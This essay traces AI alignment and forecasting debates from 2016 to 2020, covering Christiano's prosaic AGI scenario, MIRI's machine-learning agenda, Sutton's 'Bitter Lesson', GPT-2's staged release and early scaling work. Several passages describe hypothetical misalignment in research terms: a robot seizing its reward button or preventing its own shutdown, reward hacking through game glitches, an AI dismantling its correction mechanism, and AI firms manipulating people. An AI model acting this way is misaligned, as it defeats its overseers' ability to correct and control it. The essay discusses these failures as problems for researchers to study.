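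He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding "how to think". He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on the same group of methods. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (2026 to 2036).

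Christiano expected reinforcement learning to be the training method, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to get beyond human performance. Training a system to copy people aims for human performance, while rewarding it for winning games or making money sets no such limit. Text prediction, the basis of GPT-2 and GPT-3, was not part of his main scenario. Laboratories later combined the two methods, training a network on text and then using reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics, so his expectation was incomplete but not entirely wrong. According to Filan (2021), Christiano himself went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

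His example was a for-profit organisation run by a reinforcement learning system, with no human managers. A powerful enough system might beat human organisations at many tasks. It could make and sell cheaper goods, but also influence government policy, or extort and manipulate people. The shareholders might still collect the value it creates, as long as they control its computers and the signal that rewards it. While such organisations are weak enough for existing laws to govern, they would probably benefit humanity even if they reinvested every dollar.

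Problems arise when the organisations become much more powerful than their owners and the police. Nobody knows how to train the system to represent the shareholders' interests. Profit is easy to calculate, so reinforcement learning can optimise it, but Christiano saw no way to use reinforcement learning to interpret and carry out human wishes in general. He was pessimistic about humanity's prospects in a world that such organisations dominate.

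People could respond by agreeing to keep their systems weak or not to let them act alone. But anyone who cheated would gain an economic advantage, and with very powerful AI even a few cheaters might rapidly overtake everyone else. Christiano compared the problem to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity could probably handle it, but with a significant risk of trouble. The risk would be greater if AI progress were very rapid, if politics were tense, or if there were a large hardware overhang, meaning that the computers needed for a much stronger AI already exist but nobody has yet used them for one.

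Ordinary commercial competition is enough to produce Christiano's scenario, without a program rewriting its own code or a single project pulling ahead of the rest of the world. In this respect the scenario is closer to Hanson's world of many AIs than to Yudkowsky's seed AI, although Christiano was less confident than Hanson that existing institutions would keep working.

A commenter, TurnTrout, later objected to one step in the argument, writing that a trained system does not aim at reward. Reward changes the network, which may end up with a different goal. On this view, a well-chosen schedule of rewards might produce a system that does carry out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system trained on a reward need not be trying to get that reward, but replied that nobody knows how to choose rewards that would produce the right system, so the original problem remains.

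### Why work on an unlikely case first?

Christiano thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though he claimed only that it had a better than 10% chance of happening. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had chosen mathematics partly because they thought most alignment work could hardly begin without a working design. Christiano answered that if prosaic AGI is plausible, a rough design already exists. A programmer in 2016 could write code that might do superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but no one could write comparable code for alignment.

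Nobody knew which design would work, but Christiano argued that this ignorance hinders alignment research less than it seems to. In the worst case, each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability p, researchers who work only on that design have probability p of doing the right work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make them at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is 25%. He expected large-scale choices of architecture to matter most, and there are relatively few of those.

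Christiano also weighted the scenarios by how much early work would help in each. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on alignment, so an extra hour is worth more. He guessed that alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, the early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of an hour's work, and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The unlikely case therefore accounts for slightly more than half the value. He thought prosaic AGI was much more probable in the early case, because there would be little time for new discoveries.

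Work on prosaic AGI might pay off even if someone finds a new idea, because the eventual AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques. He also wrote that if alignment turns out to be very easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly now and move on.

These are good reasons for a researcher to choose the problem, but they are not a forecast that AGI will be prosaic. Most of them would still hold even if the probability of that were only a few percent.

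### Can anyone align a system they do not understand?

MIRI's main objection was that a prosaic AGI might be impossible to align. In October 2016, a month before Christiano's essay, Nate Soares wrote in a fundraising post for MIRI that people could align only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human systems. He thought developers were unlikely to find one of those designs without a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reason. In a public question session that month, Soares said that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard alignment would be without that understanding (MIRI, 2016).

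A game-playing program illustrates the intuition behind MIRI's position. Minimax, a classic planning method, chooses the move that leads to the best result if the opponent also plays as well as possible. A person can reason the same way, so a programmer can explain why the program made any given move. A programmer who finds a network by gradient descent knows how well it scored in training but may have no comparable explanation of its choices, so they have less reason to trust it in a new situation. At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) still expected that making most approaches to AGI safe afterwards would require delays of several years. It wanted developers to be able to explain reasonably well what all the important computation in their system was doing.

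Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that a problem has no solution, because showing this requires ruling out every possible solution, just as showing that a computer system cannot be hacked requires ruling out every attack. He had seen no argument against aligning prosaic AGI that came near this standard. If the problem really is infeasible, trying to solve it might at least reveal why. This would be important to know, because alignment researchers could not catch up after someone built prosaic AGI, and people would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned before they seriously considered a different approach to AI.

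Yudkowsky made the objection more specific in 2018. He expected gradient descent to produce systems that mostly do what their trainers want but have "weird squiggles", exceptions that typical training examples do not reveal. Image classifiers already had some. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described a well-known case in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). A classifier correctly identified a picture of a panda with 57% confidence, but identified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers altered the picture very slightly. Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to encounter such exceptions often, because plans that achieve difficult goals are unusual.

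Christiano answered that developers can keep training the system on the unusual inputs it meets, so most errors will get corrected. He worried about errors that nobody can undo, such as an AI dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped to train systems to stay well away from anything irreversible, which might be much easier than getting them to match human wishes exactly.

Christiano was right that MIRI had not shown alignment to be impossible, but he had a similar burden of proof for his own plan. To rule out even one irreversible failure, a developer needs good reason to think the system will behave acceptably in every situation it meets, including untested ones. Neither side had an argument that strong, so it was reasonable to work on both approaches.

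### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI was already trying both. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would spend most of its time for at least the next year studying the possibility that techniques similar to existing machine learning would lead to AGI. Its reason was recent progress in deep learning, where fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks seemed powerful and general. MIRI credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas, so Christiano was influencing its plans before he published his essay.

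In July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and cited AlphaGo among the recent advances that motivated them. They warned that better systems can be harder to control. A program rewarded for its score in a video game may find a glitch that gives it a huge score, then ignore the game its programmers wanted it to play, and a more capable program is better at finding such glitches.

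Several of the problems come down to the difference between a high score and a good result:

- **Informed oversight.** A person rewards an AI for writing good stories. The AI might plagiarise, because copying a story is easier than detecting the copy. Researchers would like the AI to produce a report that helps the person judge its work.
- **Environmental goals.** A person watches a robot and presses a button to reward it for making a sandwich. A capable enough robot has an incentive to take the button and press it itself.
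- **Mild optimisation.** Making the sandwich in the ordinary way succeeds 99.9% of the time, but someone might switch the robot off. By preventing that, the robot could raise its chances to 99.9999%. Researchers would like it to be satisfied with 99.9%.

Another problem was how a classifier can detect when its training data leave a question open. Pictures of only house cats and dogs, for example, do not settle whether a wildcat counts as a cat. Taylor discussed an existing method called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and compares their predictions for each new case. If the predictions differ by more than a tolerance ε, the learner refers the case to a person, then drops or downgrades the models that did badly. Suppose ε is 0.2 and three models give a wildcat picture probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being a cat.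 The spread is 0.8, so the learner refers the picture to a person. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the spread would be only 0.1 and the learner would classify the picture without help.

For some simple sets of models, mathematicians can prove that such a learner will very probably avoid errors larger than ε without asking too many questions. But the proof requires one of the models to be exactly right. Taylor pointed out that the real universe is too complicated for any machine to hold an exact model of it in memory, and that the method works only for very simple classes of model. The large networks that people wanted to use were far too complex for it.

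Taylor also listed the assumptions behind the agenda. One was that future AI would probably resemble a more powerful version of current machine learning, and another was that AGI would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades. A third was that researchers could make useful progress on AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer, with some human help. Taylor was not confident that all of these were true but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

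MIRI had moved only partway towards Christiano's view. MIRI (2016) described the split between its old and new agendas as the biggest update to its research plans, but Soares said in the October question session that the split was a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives, not a shift in strategy. Taylor explained in a comment on the fundraising post that the new agenda assumed a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which AGI would arrive soon and its systems would be not much more principled than the deep learning of 2016. Christiano wanted the field to concentrate on that scenario, while most of MIRI's senior staff still hoped for a more understandable kind of AGI.

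The project did not last long in its original form. Taylor and co-author Patrick LaVictoire had left by MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI (2018) reported that in 2017 it had reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other work. It still considered them highly important, and had held workshops on both the agenda and Christiano's research. An outside reviewer who had thought the 2016 pivot a mistake concluded in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* that MIRI had changed direction less than it had seemed, since most of its published work was still on agent foundations.

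MIRI cut back this work even though it concluded in the same year that AGI might come sooner than it had thought. Believing that AGI will resemble current machine learning does not make it easier to find a way to align it, and MIRI had begun other lines of research that it considered more promising.

### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote about the success of learning algorithms, which Christiano had mentioned only briefly, in *The Bitter Lesson*, published on 13 March 2019. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation had ultimately proved the most effective, by a large margin.

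Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a researcher with a fixed budget can afford 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Over a typical research project the available computation hardly changes, so the easiest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. Over a slightly longer period, programs that can use the extra computation overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. Sutton thought the two approaches could in principle coexist, but working on one takes time away from the other, and building in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation less useful to it.

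Sutton's first example was chess. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware. This dismayed many computer-chess researchers, who had spent years on methods that used human understanding of the game. They said that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton wrote that Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge so that their programs could search less, but this effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search effectively at scale, together with learning from self-play.

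The remaining cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or image features that people had designed. Modern networks dropped nearly all of this but kept convolution, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, and a few similar assumptions.

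Sutton concluded that search and learning are the methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Search uses the extra computation to examine more possibilities, and learning uses it to process more data or experience. He also thought researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe what minds contain, such as ideas of space, objects or other agents. He argued that the world is endlessly complex, so people should build only the methods that let a machine discover that complexity itself.

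Sutton agreed with part of Hanson's position in the 2008 debate, that a mind needs a vast amount of detailed content. But Hanson had doubted that anyone could get this content by feeding raw data into the right architecture, while Sutton thought general learning methods were the only practical way to get it.

The history is suggestive, but Sutton chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. He did not count the general methods that received more computation and still failed, so his examples cannot show how often the pattern holds, or when a method will succeed. A researcher who accepted the essay's argument in 1975 would have been right about chess, but would have had to wait until 1997 for a computer to beat the world champion in a match.

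### Brooks's reply

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still depended on human ingenuity, which people had merely begun to apply in different places. People designed convolution, for example, which spares a network from having to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. For most problems, someone also has to design a suitable network and training procedure. Collecting and labelling a huge dataset is another way for people to put in what they know.

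DeepMind's experiments with AlphaGo Zero's design partly support Brooks, since a newer type of layer made the program much stronger. Yet that layer contained no knowledge of Go, and Sutton had already mentioned that modern vision systems still use convolution. Brooks and Sutton disagreed partly about what counts as building in knowledge. A commenter on Brooks's blog suggested that both were right, and that designers should build in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not correct ones.

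Brooks also thought that networks without the right built-in knowledge would make mistakes no person would. One network intended for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light, an ability called colour constancy. Brooks thought tens of millions of training images were too few to teach a network this ability.

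Brooks's other complaints were about the data, power and computation that neural networks need. A network might need millions or billions of examples to learn what a person can learn from a handful. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and some computer architects thought the time it took for computation on a chip to double was going from one year to twenty. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the biggest networks, and Brooks did not think this was a sustainable way to make further progress.

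He was right that the work would become too expensive for most universities, but wrong to expect it to stall for that reason. Companies can buy more computation by spending more, even when its price falls slowly. Sutton relied on falling prices and left out rising budgets. This matters for timelines because a rising budget can make AI improve much faster than cheaper chips alone would, but only for as long as someone is willing to pay.

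### What readers took from the essay

Sutton described which kinds of method had worked best in the past. He did not claim that any particular network would become generally intelligent if it were made large enough. That claim is closer to the scaling hypothesis that other writers defended in 2020. Sutton did not mention language models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 the month before. He also wrote nothing about catastrophic risk and gave no date for AGI.

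Many readers applied the lesson to language models anyway. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook describes coming to Sutton's essay through articles titled "GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson" and "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Sutton in September 2025, called "The Bitter Lesson" perhaps the most influential essay in the history of AI and said people had used it to justify scaling up language models.

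AI researchers and engineers noticed Sutton's essay quickly. Within ten days, Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, was replying to Sutton, Brooks and a third writer, Andy Kitchen. There is much less evidence that the essay changed the minds of people who wrote about AI risk. A reader's note by Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, is marked as coming "via Gwern", which suggests that Gwern Branwen, who later wrote one of the main scaling-hypothesis essays, was sharing Sutton's essay. The note doesn't show that the essay shaped his views or anyone else's. Christiano had drawn the same lesson from the same history more than two years earlier, and MIRI had split its research team over the power of simple neural-network methods six months before that. Sutton probably gave a memorable name and a set of examples to an idea that some risk writers already held.

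### Sutton on language models

Sutton himself did not think that language models were the way to AGI. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that they mimic people and do not learn for themselves what happens when they act. He regarded the ability to achieve goals as the essence of intelligence, and did not count predicting the next word as a goal because a correct prediction changes nothing in the world. He argued that a language model in ordinary use, unlike a reinforcement learner, gets no feedback on whether what it did worked, and that it does not adjust itself even if a reply is surprising.

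Patel asked whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but that they also put in a lot of human knowledge, which his essay had warned against. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which he said would be another instance of the lesson.

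Patel's main objection was that developers can do both, by starting with a language model, which already contains a great deal of knowledge, and then training it by reinforcement learning. By then models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argued that such a model does have a goal, which is to get the problem right. Sutton replied that mathematics is unusual because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from experience. He accepted that starting from human knowledge isn't inherently wrong, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into that approach.

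AlphaGo Zero, which did better without human games, is his best example. But medicine and business have no rulebook like Go's, so human text may be much more useful there than expert games were to DeepMind. The Olympiad results count against the idea that starting from text is a dead end, although they don't show that a model can keep learning on the job, as a new employee does.

Sutton's position is awkward for anyone who cites his essay as evidence that AGI needs no new ideas. He told Patel that AI had no good automated methods for making a system generalise well from one situation to another. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, and that when this solution also works elsewhere, it is because researchers adjusted the system until it did. But he admitted that he was surprised by neural networks' success at language, and he was pleased that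 simple general methods had beaten hand-built ones.

When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once millions of AI researchers could add complicated improvements by hand, Sutton answered, "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" He called it an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

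## What did GPT-2 and its staged release change?

On 14 February 2019, a month before Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network trained only to predict the next word in internet text. GPT-2 could write a page of fairly coherent prose on many subjects. It could also answer questions, summarise articles and translate between French and English without having been trained for these tasks, though it did them mostly badly. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, but it did not suggest that GPT-2 might act against people by itself.

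### Learning tasks from ordinary text

A language model takes some text and gives every possible next word a probability. (GPT-2 works with 50,257 "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make real text more probable. Suppose a passage reads "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" and the next word is "Greek". As with AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities, the error shrinks as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. To reduce the error, the model has to learn some grammar and that people in Athens speak Greek. It writes by picking a word according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

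GPT-2 learned grammar and facts from its training text; OpenAI's programmers did not build them in. It is a transformer, a type of network that can draw on any earlier word in a passage when it predicts the next one. It had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. It chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and kept only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users.

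At the time, researchers normally taught a network a language task by giving it thousands of correct examples. The best systems began with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large body of raw data, but they still needed labelled examples of each task afterwards. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), suspected that a large enough model could learn tasks without those labelled examples, because people already demonstrate many tasks in ordinary writing. One page in the training data quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought it was better in French, where it is "parfum". A model that correctly predicts "parfum" there has translated "perfume" into French.

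To get GPT-2 to do a task, Radford and colleagues wrote text that the right answer would naturally continue. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after an article. For a translation, they listed a few English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. They called this "zero-shot" because it involved no further training. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 the next year, it called putting examples in the prompt "few-shot learning".

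### Where GPT-2 was strong and where it was weak

GPT-2 beat all earlier systems on seven of eight standard tests of word prediction, without training on any of them. The exception was a dataset whose sentences are in shuffled order, so earlier sentences don't help predict later ones. Its scores on other tasks were much more mixed.

| Test | GPT-2 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 59.2% |
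| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Questions about a given text (CoQA) | 55 | nearly 89 |
| French to English, no translation training | 11.5 | 33.5 |
| News summaries | 21.4 | 32.8 |
| Factual questions, no text to consult | 4.1% | 30–50%, with a search system |

The figures without a percentage sign measure how closely an answer matches one written by a person. On CoQA, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four basic systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, though it often seemed to answer "who" questions by picking a name out of the text. A panellist had told Yudkowsky that a Winograd score of 80 or 90% could not be reached within two years, and GPT-2's result was still below that.

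GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual list. It did better translating French into English, which surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than earlier projects used. The factual questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, got 14 of 100 right, or 17 counting three he felt he should have known.

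Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's abilities on these tasks were still far from usable. But of the four model sizes they trained, the larger ones were generally better. GPT-2, the largest, answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. Even GPT-2 had not learned all it could from its training text, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted that more computation and data would bring further improvement. This improvement with scale gave anyone forecasting AGI more reason to take notice than any single score did.

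### The staged release

In February OpenAI published the smallest model and withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code. It feared that people would use the models for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped fewer groups would have such a model at first and everyone else would have time to discuss what to do.

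In May 2019, OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release, in which it published successively larger versions of GPT-2 and studied the effects of each before publishing the next. It also shared the unpublished models with selected outside researchers.

| Public release, 2019 | Weights | LAMBADA accuracy | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 46.0% | – |
| May | 355 million | 55.5% | 6.07 |
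| August | 774 million | 60.1% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Cornell University surveys that asked people how believable they found GPT-2's writing. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the better samples for that study, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. By November it was more inclined to release the largest model, because people found its output only slightly more credible than that of the model already released.

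Another partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and used it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95% of the largest model's output, but considered this too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both machine-written and human posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. OpenAI thought a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

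When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described how OpenAI had monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Some people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about governments and skilled criminals, who would not plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

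### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many language researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. They pointed out that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought this missed the point, because showing that something is possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology. But his *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) also made a more careful case for releasing the model.

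Howard estimated that someone could train a copy in a month on 80 rented graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government trying to influence a foreign election could easily afford that, but a small organisation trying to recognise and answer the propaganda might not. Secrecy could therefore deprive defenders of the model without stopping the most dangerous attackers. Howard also valued the few months of warning. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually give others time to prepare before publishing the details, and he wanted AI researchers to keep doing the same. He ended by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

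Howard was right that others could copy GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking with other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. The chip company Nvidia trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion weights.

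OpenAI could answer the concern about defenders by pointing out that it had shared the larger models with four research institutions and published samples of their output for people building detectors. This helped a few specialists but not the wider public Howard had in mind. OpenAI largely agreed with its critics about replication. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy could no longer work once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

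Some developers copied staged release. In 2019, Hugging Face and the builders of GROVER, a similar model for generating news, held back the larger versions of their models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some people still recommended staged release, but that it can fail quickly. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering limited access in 2022.

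Staged release gives society time to adapt to what people do with a model. It offers much less protection against the danger Yudkowsky and MIRI had in mind, because an AI capable of seizing power might do so from its developer's computers before it is released.

### A step towards AGI, or fluent nonsense?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with people concerned about AI risk, was among the most enthusiastic. In a series of posts that February, he argued that GPT-2 was a significant step towards AGI because intelligence consists largely of prediction. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he discussed a story GPT-2 had written from a single sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs. GPT-2 had added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and had the heroes win and make speeches, but it was inconsistent about who was fighting and whether there were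 one or two Rings. Alexander concluded that a system cannot model language without modelling the world to some extent. He thought the brain learns in much the same way, by predicting its next sensory input, and that GPT-2's stories resembled dreams because a dreaming brain also predicts without checking against reality.

Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand the neuroscience behind the comparison, and suggested that bad prediction machines might just sound like this. When a machine-learning researcher objected that GPT-2 only blended up the internet, Alexander replied that people do the same with their experience, but blend it more finely. This is a fair answer to the claim that prediction can never amount to understanding, but it doesn't settle how much finer the blending could get. In February 2019, nobody had tried a much larger model.

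The LessWrong post *Implications of GPT-2*, by a user called Gurkenglas, suggested that if a stronger successor could predict what an intelligent person would say next in a conversation, it could simulate a group of AI safety researchers working on alignment. The idea drew on HCH, a scheme in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The post described GPT-2 as a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", the kind of agent that most earlier risk writing had assumed.

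A commenter asked whether GPT-2 was also a maximiser, since training minimises its error. Gurkenglas answered that training adjusts weights, whereas a utility maximiser chooses actions in the world by their predicted results. GPT-2 takes no such actions and gets no score after training. The commenter then imagined a very capable model that had acquired the goal of predicting well and wrote something harmful to make its predictions easier. Gurkenglas thought this was seeing "ghosts in the machine". The commenter eventually traced the worry to inner optimisers, trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training goal.

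Gurkenglas was right that accurate prediction does not by itself require a system to have goals. But in the proposed use, the model would imitate people who do have goals, so safety would depend on which people the model imitated and how well.

Others in the thread doubted that GPT-2 was near this level. One commenter expected it to fail at sorting four numbers and then, on reflection, at finding the median of five.

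Sarah Constantin developed the same kind of doubt into a theory in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She found that OpenAI's samples looked normal when she skimmed them and absurd when she concentrated. One described unicorns with a single horn and, a sentence later, with four. In another, scientists reconstructed John F. Kennedy's brain using a sample from his chest. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look.

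Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers "on autopilot". She connected this with Hanson's argument that much human talk is "babbling", in which people combine words that usually go together without following the underlying ideas. She hypothesized that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not explicit reasoning, which fitted GPT-2 well. Her main worry, like OpenAI's, was that people would use such models to deceive one another.

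### Nostalgebraist and Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought GPT-2's failures showed that the whole approach was wrong. In September 2019 he wrote that deep learning had no direct way of handling compositionality, which is how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. A pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist, who worked in AI, replied by drawing on Marcus's own 2001 book, in which Marcus had argued that a neural network may follow the rules of grammar without containing anything that looks like a rule. Networks at that time struggled even with the English past tense, but GPT-2 wrote long, grammatical sentences in many styles. Nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-2 had compositionality in some hidden form or people can write well without it, and that linguists should want to know which is true.

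Some readers on LessWrong thought this gave GPT-2 too much credit. One asked it about a dog's legs and got the answer that a dog has as many legs as a man. Fluent sentences are good evidence that a network has learned grammar, but Marcus was also asking whether it had learned what they meant.

Marcus tested this in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a 2020 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stay on a topic, and credited it with completing a prompt to say that someone who grew up in Athens speaks Greek. But when he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed this as a quirk of numbers, so Marcus asked about animals, objects and places, and GPT-2 still failed more often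 than not. It scored about 20.6% on his small benchmark.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told the *New Yorker* that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding", because people often understand sentences they could not have predicted. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

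Marcus described GPT-2 accurately, but one model's mistakes could not show what a larger one would do. In 2022 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but thought the underlying problem remained. That view became harder to defend once language models with added reinforcement learning reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

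### How many writers changed their minds in 2019?

Alexander and Gurkenglas had begun to treat text prediction as a possible route to very capable AI, a change from Christiano's 2016 scenario, which relied on reinforcement learning. But neither Alexander's post on dreams nor Gurkenglas's post gave a date for AGI. Constantin was impressed and alarmed by GPT-2, but she did not see it as a path to human-level reasoning. One of her commenters gave an optimistic case in which scaling up statistical methods was enough and AGI might be 75 years away, but doubted that scaling would be enough.

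Nostalgebraist is one writer whose change of view is on record. The 2019 essay, about language and the mind, credited the transformer's design for GPT-2's success. About a year later, after OpenAI had published two papers on scaling, nostalgebraist thought it much less likely that transformers were specially suited to language. They now seemed to be a good general-purpose design, and an older type of network might have done as well with far more computation and data.

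Before GPT-2, Christiano and many people at MIRI already took seriously the possibility that AGI would come from methods like those of 2016. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy began a major forecast of transformative AI (AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution) three months after GPT-2, but the timing doesn't show that GPT-2 prompted it.

Most of the visible change came after GPT-3. Even then, Gwern's 2020 essay on the *scaling hypothesis* said the idea was so unpopular that few organisations were likely to change how they did research. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist later wrote that enthusiasts expected the next model to be smarter mainly because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Nobody could make that argument in 2019, when the largest GPT-2 model answered 4% of factual questions correctly.

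## What did the scaling laws and GPT-3 measure?

GPT-2's scores rose with its size, but OpenAI had trained only four versions, too few to show how long the improvement would last. In January 2020 OpenAI published measurements from a much larger set of models. In May it announced GPT-3, a network with more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. The January paper measured how well models predict text. The GPT-3 paper also tested how well they performed tasks, which does not improve in any simple way as text prediction improves.

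### How OpenAI measured the scaling laws

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. As with AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities, the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The test loss is the average over a large amount of text that the model has not trained on. It is measured in nats, though some researchers use base-2 logarithms and measure it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

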